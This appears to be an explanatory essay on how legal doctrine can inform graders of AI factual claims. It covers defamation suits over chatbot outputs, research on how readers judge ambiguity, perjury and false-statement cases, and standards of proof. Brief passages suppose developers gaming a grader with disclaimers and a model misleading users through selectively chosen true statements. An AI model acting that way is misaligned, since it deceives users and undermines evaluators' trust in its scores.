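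The ruling may not help OpenAI much against other plaintiffs. Cason asked about a reader in Riehl's position, and few users know as much as he did about both the lawsuit and the software. She also found that Walters hadn't proved negligence or actual malice (knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly ignoring whether it is), so he would have lost even if she had decided the question about readers in his favor.

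In July 2026, Google failed to get a similar case dismissed in Delaware. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had sued over 22 statements that he attributes to Google's AI tools, including false claims that he had a criminal record and that women had accused him of sexual assault. Google argued that its warnings would stop any reasonable person from relying on the answers.

The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) left that argument for later. At this early stage, Judge Meghan Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and ask only whether he could possibly win. She had no evidence of which warnings Google had shown to which users. She distinguished the Georgia case because the judge there ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the Georgia court had also refused to dismiss Walters's claim at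 the same early stage.

Adams ruled that Delaware law requires proof only that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, not that anyone believed it. Starbuck did allege that one person told him a Google tool's output had led them to believe he took part in the Capitol riot. Google accepted, for this motion only, that a chatbot's answer can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't establish that point.

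The Munich court's ruling of 28 May 2026 went furthest. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". That search produced an overview that began with "yes" and described the supposed scam. Google argued that sensible users would see the links, realise that the text summarised other people's pages, and know not to trust AI blindly.

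LG München I accepted that users could check the links but held that this didn't excuse Google. German courts already apply the same principle to newspapers, because some people read only the front page. If a front-page headline makes a complete statement, the publisher is responsible for it, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made a complete statement and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link. Google would find this hard to dispute, because it promotes the feature as a way to save time.

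The court also treated the overview as Google's own statement, because it contained connections that weren't on any of the linked pages. The court gave the AI's "opinions" less protection than a person's, because an algorithm had produced them and they didn't express anyone's conviction.

The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because they concerned different readers. Cason considered one well-informed journalist who had seen repeated warnings, while the Munich court considered ordinary people using a search engine that showed them none. But the courts do seem to disagree about whether a reader's ability to check a statement matters. Riehl's ability to discover the error counted in OpenAI's favour, while the Munich court gave Google no credit for enabling its users to discover errors.

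None of these arguments would give a grader reason to score the accusations as true. A warning can change how much readers believe a false statement, and so how much harm it does, but Walters still hadn't embezzled anything. If a grader gave credit for general disclaimers, a developer could improve its score without correcting any answers.

The Munich ruling is an interim injunction, and Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal. Germany's highest civil court may take up the wider question first. A higher regional court in Hamm had imposed similar liability under unfair-competition law two weeks before the Munich ruling, and it allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

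## Do judges and ordinary readers agree on what is ambiguous?

Many of the rules courts use for unclear wording apply only after a judge has found the wording unclear. A judge who thinks an insurance policy is clear will enforce it as written without asking whether to read it against the insurer. Yet judges have no agreed test for clarity. In a lecture published by the Heritage Foundation (2018), a federal appeals judge complained that "no definitive guide exists" and that too much depends on judges' instincts. Since the late 2000s, researchers have tested such instincts in law students, the public and judges.

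### Two ways to ask whether a text is clear

Someone who calls a text ambiguous may mean that they are unsure what it says, or that readers would disagree about it. Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani surveyed nearly 1,000 law students to test whether the difference matters (*Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, 2010). One of their questions came from a real drug case. A federal law set a five-year minimum sentence for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant had 50 milligrams of LSD on blotter paper, and the drug and paper together weighed five grams.

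When the surveyed students were asked simply whether a statute was ambiguous, their answers depended heavily on which outcome they wanted. Those with strong preferences were much less likely to see any ambiguity, so caring about a result may make it harder to notice that the words allow a different one. The answers didn't show this bias when students were asked whether ordinary readers would agree on the meaning.

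*Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010) includes some of the replies that scholars and judges made to the study. William Eskridge, a law professor, objected to the survey asking which reading was "better", because students could take that as a question about what the law should be. Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that students saw only one clause of a statute that judges read in full. Even so, he wrote, every judge who heard the LSD case in his court and in the Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous, while many of the students found it clear.

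The follow-up, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani's *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), examined what readers thought statutes meant rather than whether they found them ambiguous. More than 1,500 law students said which side they wanted to win, and then which side's reading was right regardless of that preference. Some judged the ordinary meaning for themselves, others what the drafters intended, and others what ordinary readers would think.

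In one case, a man who had sold a pornographic video said he didn't know a performer was under 18. The question was whether "knowingly" in the statute covered the performer's age.

| Students who strongly wanted | Chose the government's reading as their own view | Said ordinary readers would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| the government to win | 85% | 37% |
| the defendant to win | 11% | 40% |

A gap of 74 points almost disappeared. The other cases were less dramatic. Students gave both their preference and their reading on a four-point scale from the defendant's side to the government's. The published regressions imply that each step in preference moved the reading by the following number of steps:

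| Case | Own view | Drafters' intent | Ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the seller have to know the performer's age? | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Is trading a gun for drugs a "use" of it? | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Did a liar have to know that his form would reach the government? | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Does "attorney's fee" include experts' fees? | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| All cases together | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

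Asking the students about ordinary readers reduced the influence of their preferences by about 60%, while asking about the drafters barely reduced it. The students' predictions of what a court would decide also followed their preferences. Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that people assume legislators and judges share their own good sense, but imagine ordinary readers as slightly duller than themselves.

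A less biased answer may still be wrong. Farnsworth and colleagues admit that they can't easily check what ordinary readers think, because real readers have preferences too. Their participants were also students rather than judges. A year of law school had made no significant difference in their earlier surveys, but those surveys didn't include the question about ordinary readers.

### Everyone thinks they are in the majority

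False consensus bias is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson looked for it in 120 people queueing at a park concession stand and 64 American judges at a conference. Each person read about one of two insurance disputes. In one, workers had developed a lung disease from contaminated sand, and the insurer's duty to pay depended on whether "pollution" had caused it. In the other, blasting had damaged a house, and the question was whether that was "earth movement". Participants gave their own answer and then estimated how many people out of 100 would agree.

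| Group and term | Answer | Share who gave it | Average estimate by those who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, "pollution" | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Public, "earth movement" | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, "pollution" | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

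The rest couldn't decide. For the judges, the table gives their estimates of agreement among other judges.

The public split about evenly on both terms, and each side thought it was the majority. The judges agreed more, but those in the minority expected about as much support as those in the majority. Wishful thinking doesn't seem to explain this. "Yes" meant that the insurer had to pay in half of the public's questionnaires and that it didn't in the other half, but the answers were much the same.

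The two groups also differed in how clear they found the words. The public split almost evenly on whether "pollution" applied, while judges who chose an answer said by five to one that it did not. A judge who consulted only other judges could easily conclude that the word was clear. The samples were small, and knowing that courts often read exclusions against insurers may have influenced the judges.

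Expecting about 70% of others to share one's reading is more reasonable than it looks. Suppose that, before choosing between two readings, a reader thinks every split among other people, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. Their own choice is then their only evidence, and Laplace's rule of succession puts the expected share who agree at (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%. But a judge can't use such an estimate to tell whether their own reading is popular, because it is much the same for popular and unpopular readings.

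*Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023) found the same bias on a larger scale. The researchers recruited 1,380 people and tested 25 insurance terms, including "wind damage" in a case where strong winds drove lake water into a house. On the cases designed to divide people, participants overestimated agreement by 15 percentage points on average. Across all the cases, when a reading was 10 points more popular, the people who held it expected only about 2 points more agreement. Participants slightly underestimated agreement on some readings that nearly everyone shared.

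The researchers also misjudged how readers would respond. For each case, they wrote a version that they thought the policy clearly didn't cover, but only 72% of responses to these versions were "no".

Telling people about false consensus bias doesn't seem to reduce it. Solan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Krueger and Clement in which people who had learned about the bias showed as much of it as before. Confidence also doesn't show that a judge has avoided the bias, since most of the judges were at least moderately confident in their answers.

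These findings seem to conflict with Farnsworth and colleagues' advice to ask about ordinary readers. This may be partly because Solan's participants chose a reading first, while the students who judged what ordinary readers would think didn't give their own reading of the same case. If so, a grader should think about the audience before choosing a reading, though nobody in these studies tested that directly. Asking some members of the audience would be safer still.

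### Why readers split at the edges

People agree about typical examples of a category and disagree about unusual ones. Everyone accepts that a table is furniture, but only some people accept that a lamp is. Solan and colleagues argue that insurance disputes also arise over unusual cases. Clear cases, such as whether a mudslide is "earth movement", don't need a court to decide them.

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay told 67 people about a man who phones his boss on the day of a big game and says he is too sick to work. He means to deceive, but his slight stomach ache turns out to be food poisoning. On a scale from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie), the average answer was 4.61, close to "not sure". But people were split, with 57% saying he lied, 31% saying he didn't, and only 12% unsure.

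Such splits can be hard to notice. Two people who disagree about whether contaminated sand is "pollution" may each go on thinking the other is misusing the word. Solan calls this "pernicious ambiguity". By contrast, if a contract names a ship and two ships have that name, both sides will see the problem once someone points it out.

### Can a dictionary or a word count settle it?

Judges often turn to outside evidence of what words mean. Some use a dictionary, as the trial judge in the Stocker case did with "strangle". Others search a corpus, a large collection of real texts, to see how people use a word. Lee and Mouritsen argue that this method replaces guesses about usage with evidence that others can verify.

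Kevin Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) compared dictionary definitions and usage data with people's own judgements in a series of experiments, one of which he repeated across ten examples. Neither method reliably matched how people understood the words, and the two often gave very different answers. Dictionary definitions tended to favour broad readings, while usage data favoured typical cases.

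If a sign bans "vehicles" from a park, a dictionary might define the word as anything that carries people or goods, which would cover a pram. Someone who searched newspapers instead would find mostly cars and trucks, and might conclude that a rare kind of vehicle isn't one at all. Tobia calls this inference the "Nonappearance Fallacy", because people can recognise that a word covers something even if they have never seen it used that way.

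Even with better data, a court would still have to decide whether the ban should cover everything the word can describe or only what people usually use it for. Judges can also choose which dictionary edition and definition to use. Waldon and colleagues cite research by Brudney and Baum suggesting that judges often use dictionaries to confirm what they already believe.

Jonathan Choi's *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text* (2024) separates two reasons why a judge may find a text unclear. The judge may lack information that would settle the meaning, which more research could supply, or the text may have no settled meaning for research to find.

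Choi used software that estimates how similar two words are in meaning from how people use them. If a contract covers "vehicles" and the dispute is about a scooter, the similarity of the two words gives some idea of how well "vehicle" describes a scooter. He found that the text was often indeterminate in real cases, and that the estimates varied substantially from one corpus to another, even among large and reputable ones.

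That variation supports his view that text is less objective than many judges think. It also limits the method, because each side could choose a corpus that favours it. And similarity between words is only a rough guide to how readers will understand a whole sentence, since it leaves out most of the context.

### Does disagreement prove ambiguity?

Courts differ on whether disagreement among judges shows that a text is ambiguous. An Ohio court held in 1934 that if courts in many places had read an insurance clause in conflicting ways, the clause was ambiguous. In 1992 a federal appeals court applying Ohio law refused to follow that approach and judged the words for itself.

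Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language, takes a position between the two in *Ambiguity in Law*. He accepts that disagreement alone doesn't establish ambiguity, because judges and lawyers can be wrong, but he thinks persistent disagreement among careful readers is evidence of it. He describes a familiar kind of case in which a trial court finds that a text unambiguously means one thing, an appeal court finds that it unambiguously means another, and the highest court finds that it unambiguously means a third.

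A simple calculation supports his view. Suppose careful readers get a clear sentence right 90% of the time and are equally likely to choose either reading of an ambiguous one. Three independent readers will disagree on 27% of clear sentences and 75% of ambiguous ones, so a disagreement nearly triples the odds that a sentence is ambiguous. If ten readers split five to five, the odds rise about 165-fold.

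The calculation assumes that the readers are answering the same question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?* similarly argues that a judge can learn from another judge's vote only if the two share the relevant parts of their approach to interpretation. A judge who cares only about the wording learns less from a colleague who relied on the law's purpose.

On the opposing view, disagreement among readers is enough to make a text ambiguous. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, propose settling contract disputes with large surveys and adopting the meaning that most people choose. Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Interpreting a Contract*, add that a term should count as ambiguous if no reading wins a clear majority. By that test, "pollution" was ambiguous to the people in the park, whatever the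 judges thought. *Walker on Vagueness' Three Faces* (2026) describes Alexander Walker's related proposal that courts judge clarity by the community's understanding in most cases but allow for individual circumstances when justice requires it.

A survey avoids false consensus because nobody has to guess what others think. It doesn't stop preferences from affecting answers if respondents know who will benefit, and careless readers can make a clear sentence look ambiguous. Someone also has to decide how large a "clear majority" must be.

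Part of the dispute is about the word "ambiguity", which Garner distinguishes from vagueness. "Pollution" in the sand case looks more vague than ambiguous, but readers still disagreed about it. That disagreement is what matters for scoring a claim. Its cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a drafter can replace an ambiguous word with a precise one but may need to list examples to limit a vague one.

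The appeals judge in the Heritage Foundation lecture would have judges choose the best reading of a text without first deciding whether it is clear. That would remove a step that judges handle badly, but they would still rely on their own view of the meaning, which is the judgement that preferences distorted most in Farnsworth and colleagues' follow-up.

### Asking a language model

A language model could be a cheap alternative to a survey. It is trained on far more text than a dictionary editor could read, and unlike a word count, it can process a whole sentence along with the facts of the case. In a concurring opinion in Snell v. United Specialty Insurance (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom suggested that courts might use such models as evidence of ordinary meaning.

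A judge could ask a model what share of readers would call the damage from the lake "wind damage". This would be more useful than asking whether it counts as wind damage, because researchers can check the share against a survey. If the judge asked only whether it counts, the model might give a fluent answer without revealing that readers are divided.

In 2023, Waldon and colleagues tested whether one of the leading models of the time could predict how far people would agree about a contract. Without any examples, it didn't do so reliably. Its predictions improved markedly when the prompt included data like those from the survey, but were still far from reliable. Models have improved a lot since then, so a current one might do much better. The result still shows that the contents of a prompt can change the answer, which matters in court because each side would have a reason to look for a favourable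 prompt.

The choice of model can also matter. The two models that Seo and colleagues compared agreed less often on ambiguous items than on clear ones, so a single model's answer is likely to be least dependable in the cases people go to court over. Asking several models would reveal some of these disagreements.

Models may be more useful for finding possible readings than for estimating how many people hold each one. A judge who sees only one meaning of "pollution" could ask a model for the best case for another, then use a survey to estimate how many policyholders read the word that way.

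## How does the law treat a statement that is literally true but misleading?

A sentence can be clear and literally true but still leave its audience with a false belief. A surgeon who says "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" misleads the patient if 99 of the earlier patients died. American law treats "false" and "misleading" as different faults. Perjury law punishes only false statements, while advertising and securities law also punish misleading ones. The difference depends largely on each law's purpose, and in particular on whether the listener has a fair chance to ask another question.

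### The Swiss bank accounts

The leading perjury case is Bronston v. United States (1973). Samuel Bronston owned a film company that couldn't pay its debts. At a 1966 hearing, a creditor's lawyer asked Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

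That was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had written checks on it for more than $180,000. The lawyer moved on to another question. A jury later convicted Bronston of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a deliberate half-truth in place of a proper answer can be a lie.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that in casual conversation people might take the answer to mean Bronston had never had a personal account (linguists would call this an implicature). But the perjury statute applies to a witness who "states" something he doesn't believe. Bronston had only implied the false claim, which is not perjury even if he meant to mislead.

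Burger's main reason was that cross-examination exists to deal with evasive witnesses, and one more question from the lawyer would have revealed what the answer left out. He also worried that honest witnesses, who often miss the question when they are nervous, might be afraid to testify if a jury could convict them for what an answer seemed to imply.

The defence is narrower than the phrase "literally true" suggests. The trial judge had given the example of a witness who is asked how many times he entered a store and says five, when he knows it was 50. Burger doubted that this answer was technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. That reasoning didn't apply to Bronston's answer because it didn't address the question at all.

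Oddly, this makes a witness who visibly dodges a question safer than one who gives a short, plausible number. That result makes sense only if the dodge alerts the lawyer. Burger conceded that a dodge may instead mislead, since a listener who assumes that the answer is relevant will hear it as a denial. Bronston's questioner may have heard his answer that way.

Later courts have set further limits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived guide for prosecutors, cites a case in which repeated questions at an earlier trial had made the broader subject clear to the witness. In another, the court held that a defendant can't defend a plainly false answer by inventing unstated premises for the question. A witness who says "I don't remember" can also be convicted of perjury if prosecutors prove that the witness once knew the fact and still remembered it when testifying.

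### When the question is unclear

American courts don't allow a perjury conviction for an answer to a "fundamentally ambiguous" question, because nobody can say whether an answer was false if the question has no settled meaning. The usual test comes from *United States v. Lattimore* (1955), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Owen Lattimore, a scholar of Asia, had denied being a "follower of the Communist line". The government defined the phrase one way and Lattimore another. The judge found that people of ordinary intellect could not agree on what it meant, so a jury could only guess which definition Lattimore had in mind.

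Courts apply the same test to false statements made to the government without an oath, according to a ruling published by FindLaw. Many of these cases involve forms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Falsity* describes a medical certificate for pilots with 23 questions about medical history, two of them about "convictions". An appeals court found the form fundamentally vague.

An ambiguity defence is harder to win when a phrase is merely broad. Marilyn Mosby, formerly Baltimore's chief prosecutor, stated on a form for withdrawing retirement savings that she had suffered "adverse financial consequences" in the pandemic. She argued that the phrase was fundamentally ambiguous. In *US v Mosby*, Judge Thacker (2025) rejected that argument and upheld her perjury convictions. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Baltimore Prosecutor Wins Bid to Undo Fraud Convictions* (2025) reports that the same ruling overturned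 her mortgage fraud conviction because of a faulty jury instruction about where the crime took place. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Mosby's lawyer, Patel (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take up the issue, arguing that millions of Americans a year risk prosecution over forms that use undefined legal terms.

Under the Lattimore test, a judge must predict whether ordinary people would agree on what a phrase means. Judges may be poor at this, since the judges Solan and colleagues studied expected most other judges to share their reading even when few did. A survey would be better evidence, especially when the judge's prediction could help send someone to prison.

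A defendant can also combine the two defences. According to CBS News, the former FBI director James Comey did so in October 2025, arguing that his answers to Senator Ted Cruz were literally true and that the questions were fundamentally ambiguous. In the exchange, which Lawfare reproduces, Cruz asked whether Comey was testifying that he had never authorised anyone to leak. Without waiting for an answer, Cruz asked whether Comey's former deputy, Andrew McCabe, was lying if he said otherwise. Comey declined to characterise McCabe's testimony and said that his own was "the same today". A grader scoring that reply would have to decide which question it answered, and then look up what Comey had said in 2017.

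### The man who borrowed $110,000

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) concerned a phone call rather than sworn testimony. Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, had borrowed $219,000 from a local bank in three loans: $110,000 in 2011, $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. He signed paperwork only for the first loan, according to Howe's *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges*. The bank failed in 2017, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over collecting its loans.

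In February 2018 Thompson received an invoice for $269,120.58, which included interest. He called the company handling the loans and said he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from". He said he had borrowed money and owed it, but added, "I think it was $110,000". A week later, two FDIC contractors noted that he mentioned borrowing $110,000 for home improvement. He eventually settled the debt for $219,000.

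Prosecutors charged him under a law against making "any false statement" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to four months in prison and ordered to pay the roughly $50,000 in interest, SCOTUSblog reports.

Thompson argued that he had told the truth, because he had borrowed $110,000. He had later borrowed more, but he never said that $110,000 was all he owed. The trial judge and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, thought this didn't matter because the law also covered misleading statements, and his were at least misleading.

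All nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a misleading statement can be true, and a true statement can't be false. Congress had written "false or misleading" into many other laws, including several from the same period, so he took the omission of "misleading" here as deliberate. The government argued that "any" made the phrase broader. Roberts replied that a rule about "any Ford owner" still doesn't cover people who own other cars.

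The justices did not decide whether Thompson's statements were true. Neither lower court had decided that question, so the justices sent the case back for the Seventh Circuit to consider whether a reasonable jury could find the statements false. They added that at least some context matters. Thompson accepted that his statement would have been false if someone had asked, "did you borrow $269,000?"

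Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion shows how context can make a literally true statement false. A mother finds an empty plate that had held 12 cookies and asks her daughter whether she ate them all. The girl, who did, says "I ate three." This is literally true, but in context it means that she ate only three, which is false. Context can also make a literally false statement true. A father who tells his wife that his lazy son was "a big help" with the leaves is telling the truth if she knows he is being ironic.

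Alito concluded that no clear line separates statements that are false in context from those that are merely misleading. A judge should therefore not tell a jury to acquit just because it finds a statement misleading, since the statement may also be false.

Justices Alito and Ketanji Brown Jackson differed over what the Seventh Circuit still had to do. Both noted that the trial judge had correctly asked the jury only about false statements. Alito thought the appeals court still had to decide whether any rational jury, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the government, could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that the statements were false in context. He did not say how it should rule. Jackson described much the same test, but thought the jury had already found the statements false and that no one could reasonably say it lacked the evidence to do so. She saw little for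 the appeals court to do except uphold the verdict.

Jackson's view looks strongest on the second charge, which included the remark about home improvement. The $110,000 had gone to a law firm, and Thompson never argued that the remark was true. The first charge is less clear. When someone disputes a bill by saying "I borrowed $110,000", listeners would normally take that to mean $110,000 in total. But Thompson also said "I think", and the figure he was disputing included about $50,000 he had never borrowed.

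### Laws that punish misleading truths

In Bronston, Burger explained in a footnote why fraud law is stricter than perjury law. A fraudster chooses which true facts to present and in what order, while a witness mostly answers what the lawyers ask. Advertisers and companies selling shares also choose their own words, and few of their readers get to question them.

When one American company sues another over an advertisement, the court first asks whether the advertisement is literally false. If it is, the court will usually presume that it deceived people. If it is literally true or ambiguous, the company suing has to show what message consumers took from it, usually with a survey.

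A good survey has a control group, because some people will believe almost anything about a product before they see the advertisement. Take the supplement sold as "clinically tested", whose makers had run a trial that showed no benefit. Suppose 22% of people who see the label think that a trial showed a benefit, compared with 7% of people who see the same label without those words. The words have then misled

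22% − 7% = 15%

of the audience. Courts have no fixed cutoff, but this could be enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court accepted a survey in which the name of an antacid, "Night Time Strength", misled 15% of consumers. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, another said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers.

These figures are much stricter than the weighted average that Evans and colleagues propose, under which the supplement claim passed even though it misled 15% of readers. The advertising cases come closer to the rule that a claim fails if a tenth of the audience takes it to mean something false.

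The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and brought the Firestone case, can sometimes find an implied message by reading the advertisement itself, without a survey. Kraft once advertised that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk, and stressed the calcium. Each slice did use five ounces, but processing removed nearly a third of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and an appeals court upheld its decision in 1992. Reading the advertisement is quicker and cheaper than running a survey, but it relies on officials' sense of how shoppers would understand it.

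Securities law explicitly covers statements that are true but misleading. The 1933 act that Roberts cited as a contrast in Thompson prohibits obtaining money or property through an untrue statement of an important fact, or by leaving out a fact needed to keep a statement from misleading. Lawyers call a statement that misleads because of such an omission a half-truth.

Leaving out a fact creates a half-truth only if the omission makes a statement misleading. Macquarie Infrastructure ran storage terminals for, among other things, a high-sulphur fuel oil, and investors complained that it had not warned them about a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against misleading investors. The investors had to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading.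 Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake, who tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert but not if he says nothing.

A statement of opinion can also be literally true but misleading. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that the opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it was formed. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company looked into the question seriously, and would be misled if the company had never consulted a lawyer. The company doesn't have to disclose every doubt, because reasonable investors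 know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence.

Purpose doesn't explain all of these results. Roberts relied mainly on the words of the statute and didn't explain why Congress would protect investors, but not the FDIC, from half-truths. One possible reason is that the FDIC can check what a borrower says against the bank's records, while few investors can check a company's statements that way.

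### One score or two?

Anyone designing a grader must similarly choose whether to score only a claim's truth or also what the audience comes to believe. The examples from these cases show how the two scores would differ.

| Statement | Facts | True in context? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" | 99 of the patients died | Yes | Yes |
| "I ate three", when asked about all 12 cookies | She ate all 12 | No | Yes |
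| "Alex was a big help", said ironically | Alex did very little | Yes | No, if the listener knows Alex |

The best argument for scoring only truth is that evidence about the world can settle whether a claim is true. Scoring whether it is misleading also requires evidence about readers, who vary by audience. Someone would have to survey them or guess how they would interpret the claim, and people guess badly. Writers also find it much easier to avoid false statements than to foresee every conclusion a stranger might draw. An AI model trained to avoid all misleading statements might add so many caveats that its answers become hard to find. A chatbot's user can also ask a follow-up question, as Bronston's questioner could have.

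The best argument for a second score is that a truth score alone is easy to cheat. A company could train a model to output only true statements and still use it to sell a useless supplement by carefully selecting the facts it presents. Asking a follow-up question helps only users who notice that something is missing, and most users aren't trained cross-examiners. A chatbot also selects and arranges its statements, so it is more like Burger's fraudster than his witness.

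Combining the two scores into one number would hide whether a claim is false or misleading. The difference matters because a writer has to correct or withdraw a false claim, but can often repair a misleading one by adding a sentence that gives, for example, the number of patients who survived.

Replacing the truth score with a score for belief would be worse, because a false claim can make people's beliefs more accurate. Suppose a reader thinks that 10% of first marriages end in divorce, hears that exactly half do, and believes it. If Wan's projection of 42% is right, the reader's error has shrunk from 32 percentage points to 8, so a grader that scored only beliefs would reward the false claim.

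Two separate scores therefore seem best, at least where there are resources for the second. The main difficulty is Alito's point about the missing line. Graders could put the same fault under either score, so they would need a written rule. One option is to count a claim as false if the question or the surrounding text gives it a false meaning, as with the cookies, and to use the second score for any further conclusions that readers draw.

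The second score is also expensive. Nobody could run a controlled survey on each of the roughly 190,000 claims in an evaluation the size of NewsBench. A developer could instead survey a random sample, plus the claims most likely to do harm, such as those about medicines or investments. A language model could help pick out likely half-truths if the developer checked its predictions against the survey results.

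## What do courts do when the evidence leaves a fact in doubt?

A court can know what a statement means and still not know whether it is true. The judge must still decide the case, so the result depends on which side has the burden of proof and on the standard of proof, which sets how strong the proof must be.

In *In re B (Children)*, an English child-protection case from 2008, Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system in which "the only values are 0 and 1". If the side with the burden proves that something happened, the court treats it as having happened. Otherwise the court treats it as not having happened, even if the judge thinks it might have.

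This throws information away. Suppose social workers allege three unconnected incidents of abuse, each 40% likely to have happened. A court that considered them one at a time would score each as 0, and couldn't treat any as a sign of future danger. Yet the chance that at least one happened is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Counting unproven allegations would also be hard to defend, because parents could lose their children over accusations that were probably false.

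### Where the threshold comes from

In 1968, the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed that courts decide how sure they need to be by weighing how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. Günther (2026) defends a version of this proposal in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*.

Let p be the probability that the fact is true, C₁ the cost of wrongly finding it proved, and C₂ the cost of wrongly rejecting it. If the court finds the fact proved, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C₁. If the court rejects the fact, the expected cost is pC₂. Finding the fact proved is the cheaper choice when

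(1 − p)C₁ < pC₂

which rearranges to

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If the two possible errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) quotes Justice John Marshall Harlan, who gave similar reasons for the civil and criminal standards in a 1970 case. Harlan wrote that in a dispute over money, a mistake in favour of one side is generally no worse than one in favour of the other, but that it is far worse to convict an innocent man than to free a guilty one.

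Judges rarely put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", but researchers have asked them to. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1971 survey of 106 judges and 25 jurors. The formula gives the cost ratio that would justify each answer.

| | Criminal standard | Implied cost ratio | Civil standard | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
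| Judges | 89% | 8 to 1 | 61% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Jurors | 79% | 3.8 to 1 | 77% | 3.3 to 1 |

The judges' answers fit the theory fairly well. The jurors barely distinguished between the two standards, though 25 people is a tiny sample.

Critics of Kaplan's approach object that it counts the harm of wrong verdicts but not the good done by right ones. The formula can include both if we measure the harm of each error against the correct decision on the same facts. Suppose a false conviction scores −10, a false acquittal −1, a correct acquittal 0, and a correct conviction +4 because it protects future victims. Then C₁ stays at 10 but C₂ rises from 1 to 5, and the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.67, so the critics are right that the threshold depends heavily on which benefits and harms one counts.

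Günther avoids this by counting only whether the defendant gets what they deserve, which makes both kinds of correct verdict equally good. He also treats a false conviction as more harmful the longer the sentence. In his illustration, every three years in prison add one unit of harm, so a 30-year murder sentence gives the 10 to 1 ratio. On the same scale, though, a four-year sentence would give a ratio of only 4 to 3 and a threshold of 57%, which few people would call proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

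Treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal also doesn't mean that courts will free ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict. Suppose 600 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and another 400 are each 20% likely. A court with a threshold of 0.91 would convict the first group and acquit the second. On average, it would free 80 guilty people and convict 30 innocent ones, a ratio of less than three to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) adds that a threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected number of mistakes, whatever the mix of cases. With a higher threshold, courts can expect more mistakes in total but fewer wrongful convictions.

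A developer can set a grader's cut-off in the same way. If passing a false claim about a drug dose does 20 times as much harm as blocking a true one, the grader should pass the claim only if it is more than 95% likely to be true.

### The same doubt, opposite verdicts

Suppose a newspaper reports that a builder bribed a planning officer. The officer has died, no records survive, and the builder denies it.

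In England, the *Defamation Act 2013* requires a newspaper that relies on truth as its defence to show that what it conveyed is "substantially true". If it can't, it loses unless it has another defence. The builder doesn't have to prove that the story is false. Good Law Project's *Defamation law the basics* warns writers that proving truth is often harder than they expect.

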